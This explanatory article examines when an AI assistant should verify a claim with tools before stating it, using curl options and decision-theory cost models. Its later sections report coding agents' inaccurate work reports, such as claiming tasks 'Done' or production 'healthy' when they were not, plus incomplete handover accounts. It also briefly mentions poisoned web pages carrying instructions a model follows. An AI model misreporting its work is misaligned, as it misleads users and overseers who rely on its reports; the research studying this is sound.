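# When an AI Assistant Should Check a Fact Instead of Asserting It

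## What choice does an assistant face before it states a fact?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Many assistants can also use tools to search the web, read documentation, open files and run commands on the user's computer. When asked a factual question, such an assistant can either state what its training has made likely or gather new evidence first. A check is any use of these tools to gather evidence on a claim before stating it.

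Assistants sometimes check too little and sometimes too much. A missed check happens when the assistant states a claim that was worth checking first. An unnecessary call happens when it uses a tool with no realistic prospect of improving the answer enough to justify the call. Researchers also call this habit tool overuse or over-search. Both errors occur in chat assistants that search the web and in coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps.

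### A question about curl

Suppose a user asks a coding assistant whether curl, a command-line program for transferring data over the internet, has an option called `--follow`. An option is a word the user adds to a command to change what it does. `--location`, or `-L` for short, has long been the option that makes curl go to the new address when a web server replies that a page has moved. An assistant answering from memory may well reply that there is no `--follow` and that the user wants `-L`.

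That was correct until 10 September 2025, when version 8.16.0 added `--follow`, according to curl's *Changes in 8.16.0* (2025). It is still correct on many machines. Ubuntu's *curl* package page lists the older version 8.5.0 for Ubuntu 24.04. So a model whose training text ends in early 2025 will tend to mislead a user with a new curl, and a model trained on more recent text will tend to mislead a user on a standard Ubuntu 24.04 machine. More training data would not help either model, because the answer depends on which machine the user has.

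An assistant can quickly check whether the installed curl has a `--follow` option by running `curl -h all`, which prints the full list of options. The more obvious command, `curl --help`, prints only the most important and frequently used ones, as curl's online guide explains. That short list, which curl's developers keep in a test file, does not include `--follow`. An assistant that ran only the short command would wrongly report that the option doesn't exist, and the command's output would seem to support the error.

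### Where the answer comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. The model computes these probabilities from its weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, and its context, which is all the text in front of it, including the user's question and the answer so far. What a model can answer from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge. This process does not look anything up. It produces sentences about well-documented options and invented ones in the same way, and they can read exactly alike.

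To call a tool, the model writes a structured request instead of prose for the user. The request names a tool and its arguments, such as the shell and the command `curl -h all`. A program outside the model runs the command and adds the printed list of options to the context. The model then continues predicting. Its weights haven't changed, but it can read the answer in the context instead of recalling it. It still has to format the request correctly and interpret the result. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes both requirements in its test of tool use and treats fees and delay as drawbacks of each call.

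A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with 600 billion parameters, for a person's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper argues that the usual training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

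In code, hallucinations are easy to confuse with ordinary bugs. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates the two by asking whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it depends on. A debugger could fix a wrong loop bound, but not an import of a package that was never published. The researchers tested 17 models with downloadable weights on 270 requests that no program could satisfy. One request was to compile a program with `-Zsecure-runtime`, an option the Rust compiler does not have, and 16 of the 17 models went along with it. Fluent detail is apparently no evidence that an option exists. One of those models, gpt-oss 120B, described the option as unstable, gave installation commands for the compiler version that supposedly supports it, and added a troubleshooting table.

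Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the claims an assistant makes with 80% confidence, about 80% should be true. The usual measure is expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, use ten) and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

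$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are the share of correct answers and the mean confidence in that bin. If an assistant claims 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets 70 right, the gap in that bin is 0.2. But a low error isn't enough to make an assistant useful. An assistant that is right 60% of the time and states 60% confidence in every answer has zero error, yet its user learns nothing about which claims to doubt. Confidence helps in choosing what to check only if it is higher for true claims than for false ones.

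### Assert, hedge, abstain or check

The assistant's simplest choice is to assert an answer. The user with the curl question immediately gets "No, use `-L`", with no hint that the answer depends on the version. If that "no" is wrong, the user may never find out, since they have no reason to try the option. They would discover a wrong "yes" as soon as they tried it, because curl rejects options it does not have.

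It can also assert with a stated doubt, such as "I don't think so, but recent versions may have added it." This is a better answer, mainly because it names what the answer depends on, but the user still has to check. A stated doubt also does little good if the assistant then ignores it. Dasu and colleagues found that in about 19% of hallucinations, the model warned that the thing might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. Another 66% were complete fabrications with no caveat. Both figures are rough, because the automated judge matched human labels for the type of behaviour only 67% of the time.

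Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that one does not know. "I can't tell whether your curl has that option" is true and takes no work to produce, but on its own it is not much help. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models can act on their own uncertainty, describes abstaining as the basic defensive response and asking well-chosen questions as the most sophisticated one. An assistant with no access to the user's terminal could ask the user to paste in the output of `curl --version`, which is really a check that the user carries out.

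Finally, the assistant can check by running `curl -h all`. It then replies either that the installed version has `--follow`, or that the user is on 8.5.0 and the option arrived in 8.16.0. The lookup itself is fast. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, built a conventional program that tests commands against the installed tools and their help texts, and it took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once it had stored the list of options. A language model needs more time and computation because it has to write the request and read the reply. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how likely the first answer was to be wrong and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

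### Kinds of claim and what settles them

"Does curl have `--follow`?" could be a question about at least three things: the newest version of curl, the manual, or the copy installed on this computer. A different check settles each one. What a model learned in training can fail to answer them for four reasons: the model never learned the fact, learned it wrongly, learned something that has since changed, or could not have learned it from any training text.

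| Kind of claim | Example | Cheapest decisive check | Why memory may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the machine | Which curl is installed, whether a file exists, whether the tests pass | Print the version, open the file, run the tests | Never knowable from training |
| Behaviour of a tool | What curl sends after a redirect | Run it on a harmless input | Learned wrongly, or true of another version |
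| Content of documentation | Whether the manual lists `--follow` | Open the manual for the installed version | Out of date, or never learned |
| Calculation | A product of two very large numbers | Calculator or code interpreter | Never learned, so the model must work it out |
| Stable public fact | A capital city, a scholar's birthday | A reference work or one search | Never learned or learned wrongly, mostly for obscure facts |
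| Changing public fact | The latest version of curl | The publisher's live page | Out of date |

The state of a machine can also change after the assistant has looked, leaving its context out of date. Althoubi tested this with edits to Python files. An agent reads a file, the file shifts by one line, and the agent then replaces "lines 40 to 52" as it remembers them. After a one-line shift, edits addressed by line number silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the exact text to be replaced never landed in the wrong place, because this kind of edit checks for the quoted text and fails if it no longer matches. An agent may therefore need to reread a file that it read ten minutes ago.

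An assistant's training text may be wrong about how a tool behaves. For example, curl's `-X` option sets the method of a web request, such as GET or POST. Combined with `-L`, which follows redirects, it forces that method on every request in the chain, whatever the server replied. The new `--follow` option adjusts the method according to the server's response. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Follow redirects but differently* (2025) that this was possibly what people had thought curl was doing all along. If many people did think so, some presumably wrote it down, and a model trained on what they wrote has learned their mistake.

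For calculations, reliability matters more than knowledge. Sun and colleagues distinguish three questions, "Do I know this?", "Can I compute this?" and "Can I execute this reliably?". Their easy items include 235 × 48 and the output of `print(2+3)`, which most models can work out unaided. Their hard items include trillion-scale arithmetic and tracing a 20-step algorithm. When tracing the algorithm, the model has all the rules and information it needs but still tends to make a mistake at some step.

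Public facts differ mainly in how quickly they go out of date. An assistant can state the capital of France without searching. The number of curl's command-line options changes more often: *curl 8.13.0* (2025) lists 268 in April 2025, *CRA compliant curl* (2025) gives 272 for that September, and Stenberg (2025), in *[RELEASE] curl 8.17.0*, announced 273 in November. A model that learned any of these numbers correctly could be wrong today. The curl manual recommends a single command, `curl https://curl.se/info`, to check for the latest version.

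The tools in the table's third column also differ in what they return. Xuan and colleagues call web search an evidence tool, since its results may be noisy or wrong, and a code interpreter a verification tool, since it returns a determinate result. They group document retrieval with search, and calculators and database queries with the interpreter. In their experiments, the two kinds of tool shift a model's stated confidence in opposite directions. Whether a tool provides evidence or verification also depends partly on the claim. `curl -h all` prints the same list every time, so it verifies that the help text mentions `--follow`, but it is only evidence about what curl will send after a redirect. An interpreter returns the exact result of the program the model wrote, but that program may not answer the user's question.

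### Documentation and behaviour

An assistant can check what a tool does by reading its documentation or by running it. Reading takes little effort and usually gives the same answer as running the tool, but documentation can describe things the tool doesn't do or leave out things it does.

Documentation often leaves things out. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) reports from tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that the `--effort` option accepts a value missing from the five in the help text. The `--permission-mode` option accepts the value `default`, yet the error message that lists the permitted values omits it. Soldani concludes that "A help string is not an enumeration", meaning that a listed value is probably supported, and an unlisted one may be too. Althoubi's checker had a similar problem. It wrongly flagged 198 of 1,986 valid commands, each time because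 it had failed to extract a real option from the help text or manual. Some of these errors came from clumsy parsing, which a language model reading the same page might avoid. The risk is small with curl, because the guide presents `-h all` as the complete list. For most tools, though, an assistant has weaker grounds for saying that an option or value doesn't exist when the help text omits it than for saying that it exists when the help text lists it.

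The omissions get worse as documentation ages. Soldani counted 62 long options in Claude Code's help in late August 2026 and 67 eleven weeks later, and curl's manual includes a warning that it probably does not fully cover versions later than its own. An assistant that searches the web for a manual page can easily find one for the wrong version.

Documentation can also describe things that do not work. Before version 8.17.0, curl's manual said that the `--krb` option would "Enable Kerberos authentication", a way of logging in securely, for file transfers over FTP. A faulty change had broken the feature completely in May 2024. Nobody noticed until a security report revealed the fault in September 2025, and Stenberg, who had made the change himself, concluded that nobody had been using the feature. During those sixteen months, an assistant relying on the manual would have believed that the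 feature worked. A web search would probably have supported that belief, since nobody had reported the fault. Only an attempt to log in would have revealed it. Version 8.17.0 removed the feature but kept the option's name, with a note in the documentation that it "has no function anymore", so confirming that the option exists does not show that it does anything.

Smaller mismatches are common enough that researchers build detectors for them. *DocPrism* (2025) reports a function in the open-source project Hoppscotch that should return the highest index plus one, according to its comment, but returns only the highest index. *READU* (2026), which looks for errors in README files, the introductory pages of software projects, lists 27 cases of invalid instructions, such as commands with broken syntax or references to missing files. The detector also raised 14 false alarms over documentation left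 incomplete on purpose, as an example or a partial list.

Soldani labels the results of observation "configuration-specific", meaning that they record what one installation did on one date. Some commands are also too risky to try. An assistant can find out what `curl --follow` does by fetching a test page, but to find out what a deletion option does, it has to read the manual or copy the user's files first.

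## When is a check worth what it costs?

Printing curl's list of options costs almost nothing, whereas testing a deletion option safely means copying the user's files first. To weigh such costs against the harm of a wrong answer, one can borrow the value of information, an idea from decision theory that Ronald Howard set out in a 1966 paper. Howard imagined a construction company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. How much should the company pay to learn its rivals' lowest bid before submitting its own? At most, it should pay the difference between the profit it can expect when it knows that figure and the profit it can expect when it doesn't. With $a$ for an action, $x$ for what an observation might reveal and $U$ for the value of the outcome, this is

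$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]\Bigr]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U\mid a]$$

In the first term, the agent chooses an action after making the observation, and in the second it chooses before. The observation is worth making if VOI outweighs the resources it uses. *ToolGate* (2026), which trains a controller for agents that call image-reading tools, treats a tool call as this kind of trade-off.

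Thinking also uses resources. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989) defined the value of further computation as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the computation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a similar theory around 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that in their theory, an agent keeps computing as long as some computation has positive value, then takes the action that looks best. A tool call fits both theories because it takes computation to write and brings in outside information.

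### The rule

Let $p$ be the chance that the assistant is right from memory, and $q$ the chance that it is right after checking. Let $L$ be the loss from a false claim compared with a true one, and $c$ the cost of the check in the same units. An assistant that asserts can expect to lose $(1-p)L$. One that checks first can expect to lose $(1-q)L+c$. Checking is therefore better when

$$(q-p)\,L>c$$

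Checking is not worthwhile for a question about the capital of France, because $p$ is already close to 1, or for one about a company's unannounced plans, because no search will raise $q$.

A check has no value if it cannot change what the assistant says or does. Suppose the user wants any option that makes curl follow redirects, and the assistant will recommend `-L` whether or not `--follow` exists. Running `curl -h all` would show whether `--follow` exists, but the reply would be the same, so $q$ equals $p$ and the call is wasted. In Howard's formula, if one action is best for every possible $x$, that action maximizes both terms and VOI is zero. Horvitz and colleagues worked through a medical case with the same structure. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and putting her on a ventilator is the better choice only if the probability of respiratory failure is above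 some threshold. More analysis helps only if it might move the probability across that threshold.

A check can change what the assistant says even if it leaves the claim unchanged, because it may let the assistant drop a needless warning. A check that is useless alone can also be valuable for what it leads to. For example, `curl --version` doesn't show what `--follow` does, but it shows which version of the manual to open. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) traces this distinction between a check's value alone and the value of what it leads to through the research on deliberation.

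The assistant can also abstain. If $A$ is what the user loses by getting no answer instead of a right one, the assistant should choose the option with the smallest expected loss: $(1-p)L$ for asserting, $A$ for abstaining or $c+(1-q)L$ for checking. Without tools, it should assert only if its chance of error, $1-p$, is below $A/L$. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives an equivalent threshold for deciding whether to publish an AI-written document. If a reliable document does good $V$ and an unreliable one does harm $H$, publication makes sense when the probability that the document is reliable is at least $H/(V+H)$. If the harm would be nine times the good, this threshold is 90%.

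### An example in tool calls

When users of coding agents challenged a false or unsupported claim about the agent's work, dealing with it took a median of 19 tool calls, as Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. So let $L$ be 19 calls and $c$ be one call. If the check always finds and corrects the error, $q$ is 1, and checking pays when

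$$1-p>\tfrac{1}{19}\approx 5.3\%$$

If the check finds only 80% of errors, $q-p$ is $0.8(1-p)$ and the break-even point rises to $1/(0.8\times 19)$, or about 6.6%. If it also turns 2% of right answers into wrong ones, for example because a search returns a page for the wrong version, the break-even point rises to about 8.9%.

Now suppose abstaining is as bad for the user as three calls. With the 80% check available, the assistant should assert when its chance of error is below 6.6%, check when it is between 6.6% and about 53%, and abstain above that. The upper limit exists only because the check fails silently. If the assistant can tell when a check has failed, as when a search returns nothing, it can abstain then. The expected loss from checking is then at most $1+0.2\times 3=1.6$ calls, so the assistant should always try the check before abstaining.

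The rule concerns expected loss, so it should use the mean rather than the median. The mean was about 35 calls, because a few cases took very long to sort out, and using it lowers the break-even point for a perfect check to 2.8%.

But the calculation assumes that someone notices every error and has it repaired. Yang and colleagues also included only cases in which the user objected and the agent then admitted the problem, so errors that were too small to mention or that nobody spotted are missing. The agent also spent some of the 19 calls finishing work it had wrongly reported as done. An early check would avoid the confusion but not that work. So 5% is a rough guide for coding agents, and a chat assistant answering a trivia question would need its own figure for $L$.

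### What a check costs

The fee is the easiest cost to measure, and it is small for a single question. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, report that web search cost $0.94 and $5.80 for a whole task when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 decided when to search. Their search tasks have between 314 and 500 questions, so the fee was less than two cents a question. Each day, a service with a million such questions would still pay thousands of dollars.

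Each call also uses tokens for the request and for whatever the tool returns. The returned text stays in the context, where it takes up limited space and can distract the model from the rest of the task. *EAVer*, a fact-checking system described below, therefore condenses each set of search results into a short memo before judging the claims.

The harm from waiting is harder to estimate because it depends on what is being delayed. A few seconds hardly matter in a chat. In the ventilator case, treatment loses value the longer a patient in respiratory failure goes without it. Horvitz and colleagues therefore model the benefit of acting as declining over time, which changes the threshold for acting.

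A check can do harm even when it costs no money. A search query goes to an outside company, and if the assistant pastes in an error message, it may send a customer's name or an internal file path along with it. Running a command can change the thing being tested. A theorem of I. J. Good's implies that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, but *The Value of Knowledge*, a philosophical paper on the theorem, points out that the theorem assumes the experiment itself does not affect the state of the world in any relevant way. That assumption holds for printing a help text but not for running a database migration to see whether it works.

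Web pages can also contain text written to mislead a model. In theory, an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly can expect evidence to help it, or at least not to hurt it. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) notes that language models don't update perfectly and that "poisoned" search results can leave them more uncertain than before. That lowers $q$, possibly below $p$. A page may also contain instructions that the model follows, which can do damage well beyond the claim it was checking.

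Researchers often combine these considerations into one number. *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scores a model by its accuracy minus $\alpha$ times the share of questions on which it uses a tool. It sets $\alpha$ at 0.2 for a calculator, 0.4 for a search engine and 0.6 for a call to a stronger reasoning model. Since a right answer counts as 1, $\alpha$ corresponds to $c/L$, and a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by at least 40 percentage points. In the tool-call example, $c/L$ was about 0.05, so a model trained on the 0.4 setting would skip most of the checks that a coding agent ought to make.

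In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) instead multiply the reward by a discount $\gamma$ when the model retrieves a document. Retrieval is then worthwhile when $\gamma q\ge p$, which is the same rule with $L=1$ and $c=(1-\gamma)q$. With a discount of 0.9 and an 80% chance of being right after retrieval, the model should answer from memory only if its chance of being right without retrieval is above 72%.

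### What a false claim costs

The same kind of mistake can be harmless or serious, depending on what the user does next. Yang and colleagues describe one report that had a wrong count, but its comparison of directories was still usable. In another, an agent said a fix was "already on that PR", or pull request (a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase). The project had accepted that pull request more than an hour before the fix existed, so anyone who believed the report would have thought the project already contained the fix. Yang and colleagues conclude that the depth of checking should depend on the decision the report supports.

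Whether a mistake can be undone often matters more than how likely it is. A user who tries a curl option that doesn't exist loses a few seconds, but if the assistant is wrong about which files a deletion command will remove, the user may not be able to recover them.

Users also don't spot every error. If they notice a share $n$, then

$$L=n\,L_{\text{repair}}+(1-n)\,L_{\text{unnoticed}}$$

Suppose users notice half of an agent's errors and each repair takes 19 calls. If the unnoticed errors do no harm, the average loss per error, $L$, is 9.5 calls, and a perfect one-call check is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 10.5%. If each unnoticed error does twice the damage of a noticed one, $L$ is 28.5 calls and the break-even point falls to 3.5%. Unnoticed errors are probably more harmful in agent work, because later steps build on them. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent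 reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten. After the user questioned the number, the agent had to correct a saved status file, and the correction needed another pull request to reach the main copy of the project. If nobody had asked, a later session would have read 14 in that file and had little reason to doubt it.

### Forty claims and five checks

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, and the assistant can't check them all. Picking a few at random does little good. Bańka and Chudziak give the example of a text with 40 claims, two of them false, and a reviewer who checks five. The probability of missing both false claims is

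$$\frac{\binom{38}{5}}{\binom{40}{5}}=\frac{35\times 34}{40\times 39}\approx 0.76$$

If the reviewer initially thought the text was equally likely to contain no errors or two errors, a clean result would raise the probability that it had none to only about 57%. Raising that probability to 80% would take 20 checks, all with clean results.

An assistant can do much better if it knows something about its claims. When every check costs the same and there is room for $K$ of them, the best choice is the $K$ claims with the largest expected gains, as Wu and colleagues set out in a framework that separates a model's need for a tool from the tool's benefit and its affordability. When costs differ, the natural order is by expected gain per unit of cost, $(q-p)L/c$. Suppose the 40 claims make up an installation guide, with the following invented but plausible figures:

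| Claims in the guide | Number | Chance of error | Loss if false, in calls | Calls per check | Errors the check finds | Expected gain per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background facts | 28 | 1% | 5 | 1 | 80% | 0.04 |
| Options of one program | 8 | 15% | 19 | 1 | 80% | 2.3 |
| State of the user's machine | 3 | 20% | 40 | 1 | 100% | 8 |
| What a deletion command removes | 1 | 5% | 400 | 2 | 90% | 9 |

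With five calls available, the assistant should check the deletion command and the three claims about the machine, which avoids an expected loss of 42 calls. If it chose by chance of error alone, it would check the three claims about the machine and two of the options, and avoid a loss of about 29. Checking five claims at random would avoid about 8. The background facts are not worth checking, however many calls are available. The options are worth checking, since the gain of 2.3 calls is more than the one call a check takes, but the assistant has better uses for its five calls.

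That ranking treats every check as separate. If all eight options belong to curl, one run of `curl -h all` checks them together, for an expected gain of about 18, and moves to the top of the list. The best plan is then to print the options, check the deletion command and check two of the claims about the machine, which avoids a loss of about 52. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to save searches in a similar way when it checks the claims in a long text. The model groups claims about the same subject and rates its confidence in each claim as high, medium or low. It searches only for groups that contain a medium or low rating. The best version averaged 3.14 searches per text, compared with 15.6 to 106.9 for five earlier systems, and separated supported from unsupported claims more accurately.

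The value of a shared check is easy to overestimate. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated the review of facts that language models had extracted from documents, where many facts may mention the same person or place. A common shortcut ranks each shared entry by its chance of error times the number of facts that use it. This left about 4 to 5 percentage points more of the original errors in place than a plan based on which facts each review would fully repair. A fact with both the wrong person and the wrong relation stays wrong after someone corrects the person. In the same way, curl's list of options can confirm whether an option exists, but a guide that also misdescribes what the option does would still be wrong after that check. The gain of 18 is therefore an upper limit.

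The opposite mistake is to spread a small budget too thinly. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) compared ways of allocating checks to answers to school mathematics problems, where each answer needed enough favourable evidence to be certified. When the budget was small, dividing the checks evenly certified almost no answers. Concentrating on the answers most likely to pass, and on the checks that gave the most evidence for the effort, worked much better. But answers that are likely to pass often need no check, so this may be a poor way to find errors. *BudgetVerify* (2026), which chooses between no check, a light check and a full re-solving of financial questions, found large gains from the first checks and smaller gains from later ones for all six models it tested.

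### Working with rough estimates

The rule above is hard to apply because an assistant does not know $p$, $q$ or $L$. Even after a call, it can't observe the call's value, because a single run does not show what would have happened without the call, as *ToolGate* notes. Its estimate of $p$ can be badly wrong. When Ding and colleagues asked a model how confident it was about obscure facts, the expected calibration error was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. To know $q$, the assistant would have to predict what a tool will return before calling it, and $L$ depends on plans that the user may not have mentioned. Working out the best sequence of checks is harder still. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the general problem as intractable, so researchers judge one step at a time instead, as this rule does.

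Rough estimates are often good enough, though, because mistakes near the threshold do little harm. With the perfect one-call check and $L$ at 19, an assistant that puts its chance of error at 4% when it is really 8% will wrongly skip the check, for an expected loss of $0.08\times 19-1$, or about half a call. The loss is large only when the estimate is far off. If the assistant's estimate is 1% and the true chance is 40%, the expected loss is 6.6 calls. So the assistant mainly needs to tell claims that are almost certainly right from claims that are quite likely wrong, and it can do that by sorting them into three or four classes.

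Tolpin and Shimony (2010), in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection*, found that crude estimates of the value of information saved a good deal of computation while making the resulting decisions only slightly worse. Ding and colleagues cut a model's calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029 by adjusting its stated confidence to match its record on similar questions. They also tested an agent that had to open data files without knowing their format. A small program guessed each feature of the format from the file's name and was right about 67% of the time. The agent's efficiency fell gradually as the guesses got worse, and even noisy guesses helped.

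The harder problem is that a claim can be put in the wrong class. Adjusting stated confidence won't help if the model is equally confident in true and invented claims, and it may well be confident when it supplies a troubleshooting table for a compiler option that doesn't exist. Sorting claims by kind is safer than sorting them by confidence. A statement about the current state of the user's machine should be checked however confident the model is, because no training text could have contained it. Similarly, a command that deletes files belongs in the high-loss class regardless of the model's confidence.

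The assistant can't tell the user's purpose from the kind of claim. Someone who asks about `--follow` may be curious, or may be about to put it in a script that runs on a thousand servers. The assistant can ask, but that is also a check, and it takes the user's attention. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had agents weigh that burden against the expected benefit of a question in a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-set confidence thresholds for each task, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty.

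## How often do assistants state things they could have checked?

Nobody has directly measured how often assistants skip a check worth making. Researchers would need to know whether each claim was true, whether the assistant had already looked, whether looking would have settled the question, and how much harm an error would have done. Published studies record one or two of these. The closest figure comes from coding agents' reports on their own work, in which about one checkable claim in five was false or went beyond the evidence. Many of those claims needed another check, but for some the agent only had to read its existing output more carefully.

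### Work reports by coding agents

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually writes a short report on what it changed and whether the result works. These reports are useful for finding missed checks because the session log shows which commands the agent ran and what they returned. Yang and colleagues studied reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. They sampled 500 sessions at random, chose one report from each session that had one, and kept 435 after removing those that were outside the study's scope or too unclear to classify. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the work that preceded it, and a second verified the labels. The study counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went further than the log could support. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

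Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Sixty-two had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The rate per claim is lower. Yang and colleagues scored two automatic detectors on 2,356 claims from 409 of these reports, and the published scores imply that 484 of the claims, about 21%, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if the errors were spread randomly, around 70% of reports would have had at least one. The actual share is about half that because the errors cluster. The 57 reports with three or more errors must contain at least two-thirds of the total.

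Neither figure is an estimate for coding agents in general. Yang and colleagues describe 37.24% as a property of their sample because taking one report per session gives reports unequal chances of selection. The developers had also chosen to share their logs and were working in public repositories.

The researchers measured the time and effort lost to a bad report using the separate collection of 286 disputed claims that gave the tool-call counts in the previous section. Sorting out a case also took a mean of 4.3 further messages from the user (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6), and a tenth of cases took more than 32 minutes. These times exclude the user's own reading and testing, because the clock stopped while the agent waited for the user. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, though some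 of them were probably annoyed by the broken software as much as by the report.

### Missed checks and misread evidence

Yang and colleagues could compare 339 of the disputed claims with the log closely enough to say what had gone wrong, and they sorted these claims into four categories. A few claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%. The last column of this table is a rough division based on the cases they describe, and isn't part of their coding.

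| Category | Claims | Example | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the requested pull request has not changed | Missed check |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | A wrong count of files that the agent has just listed | Misread evidence |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A false rule about what a program prints | Missed check |
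| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A health result that belongs to an older version | Misread evidence |

In the plainest case of a missed check, an agent was trying to explain why a program called Fractor had not printed its completion message. It stated that Fractor doesn't print "Fractor is done!" in a dry run, which previews changes without making them. The user then showed it a dry run that contained the message. The agent could have safely tested its claim with one command. Had the user accepted the claim, the investigation would have ended with the real cause still unknown.

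In another case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests that all passed, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done." The pull request it was supposed to update still showed conflicts. The agent had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy. The tests couldn't show where the code had been pushed. The agent needed to look at the pull request, which it did only after the user complained.

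An agent reported production "deployed and healthy" just after pushing a fix to a live service. The log showed a healthy result, but for an older version. The old process was still running and the new build had not started. The agent had run a suitable check but misread the result, even though the version number was already in its context. Even if it had noticed the mismatch, it would have needed to check again later to find out whether the fix had gone live.

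By this division, roughly four-fifths of the disputed claims were missed checks. That share is probably too high for agents' errors in general. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong count, so disputes over-represent overstated success. The category also includes 71 claims about code that failed under some condition the agent had promised to handle. In one of these, two tests on database indexes passed, but the code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys already had a certain form. The agent could have caught this only by thinking of such a table first, and a rule about when to check doesn't help an agent think of new cases.

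The clearest missed checks are the 17 false technical rules and the 56 claims in which the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. Together they make up a little over a fifth of the 339 claims. In one of the 56, a rebuilt plugin started in 19 milliseconds when tested against a stand-in for the real program. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt.

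Sometimes more checking would not have helped. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave coding agents from eight models repair tasks in which something outside the agent's control blocked the work, such as source files that only an administrator could change. In 98.6% of runs that needed outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to tell that it needed help, on average within eight steps. It then made 39 more tool calls on average, and 34% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, the agents nearly always named the obstacle in their messages, but 35.7% of the messages gave an incomplete account of what the agent had finished or verified.

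The handover tool also led to a few missed checks. In ten runs, the assistant gave up on a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, so one more retry would have shown that the task was still possible.

### A detector for unsupported claims

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program to find unfaithful claims automatically. It gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the report and the log of the preceding work. Following the categories above, the model picks out the claims, compares each with the log and returns a verdict with its evidence. For the baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims in the report.

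FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, and the baseline scored 80.42%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, and macro-F1 averages it over faithful and unfaithful claims. Based on counts calculated from the published percentages, FaithDetector missed 63 of the 484 unfaithful claims, and the baseline missed 195. FaithDetector wrongly flagged 42 of the 1,872 faithful claims, and the baseline wrongly flagged 78. Unlike the baseline, FaithDetector caught an agent's claim to have built a list with "infinite scroll" when the code fetched more items only after the user pressed a button.

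These scores measure agreement with the researchers' own labels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels and the detector may share errors. The detector also has only the log as input, so it can flag to an agent that the log does not support "the fix is live" but can't check whether the fix is live.

One of FaithDetector's disagreements with the human labels helps clarify what counts as a missed check. An agent reported that `npm install`, which downloads the packages a JavaScript project needs, had generated a file called `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file had not existed beforehand and that the installation had succeeded in the same directory. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent never listed the directory afterwards, but the researchers accepted it because npm normally writes this file during an installation.

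The researchers' answer is better under the rule for when a check is worth making. The claim could have been wrong, because an npm setting can turn lock files off. But even if the chance of that were 1% and an error took 19 tool calls to fix, a check would save only 0.19 calls on average and use one. A count of every claim the agent hadn't confirmed would include many like this and greatly overstate how often agents fail to check.

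### What agents read before they act

Besides the claims in its work reports, an agent relies on facts that it never states. If it calls a function with arguments remembered from training, it assumes that the function still takes them. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied which documents coding agents open in 557 SWE-chat sessions. Of the 94,813 events they extracted from the logs, 3,033 (3.2%) involved documentation.

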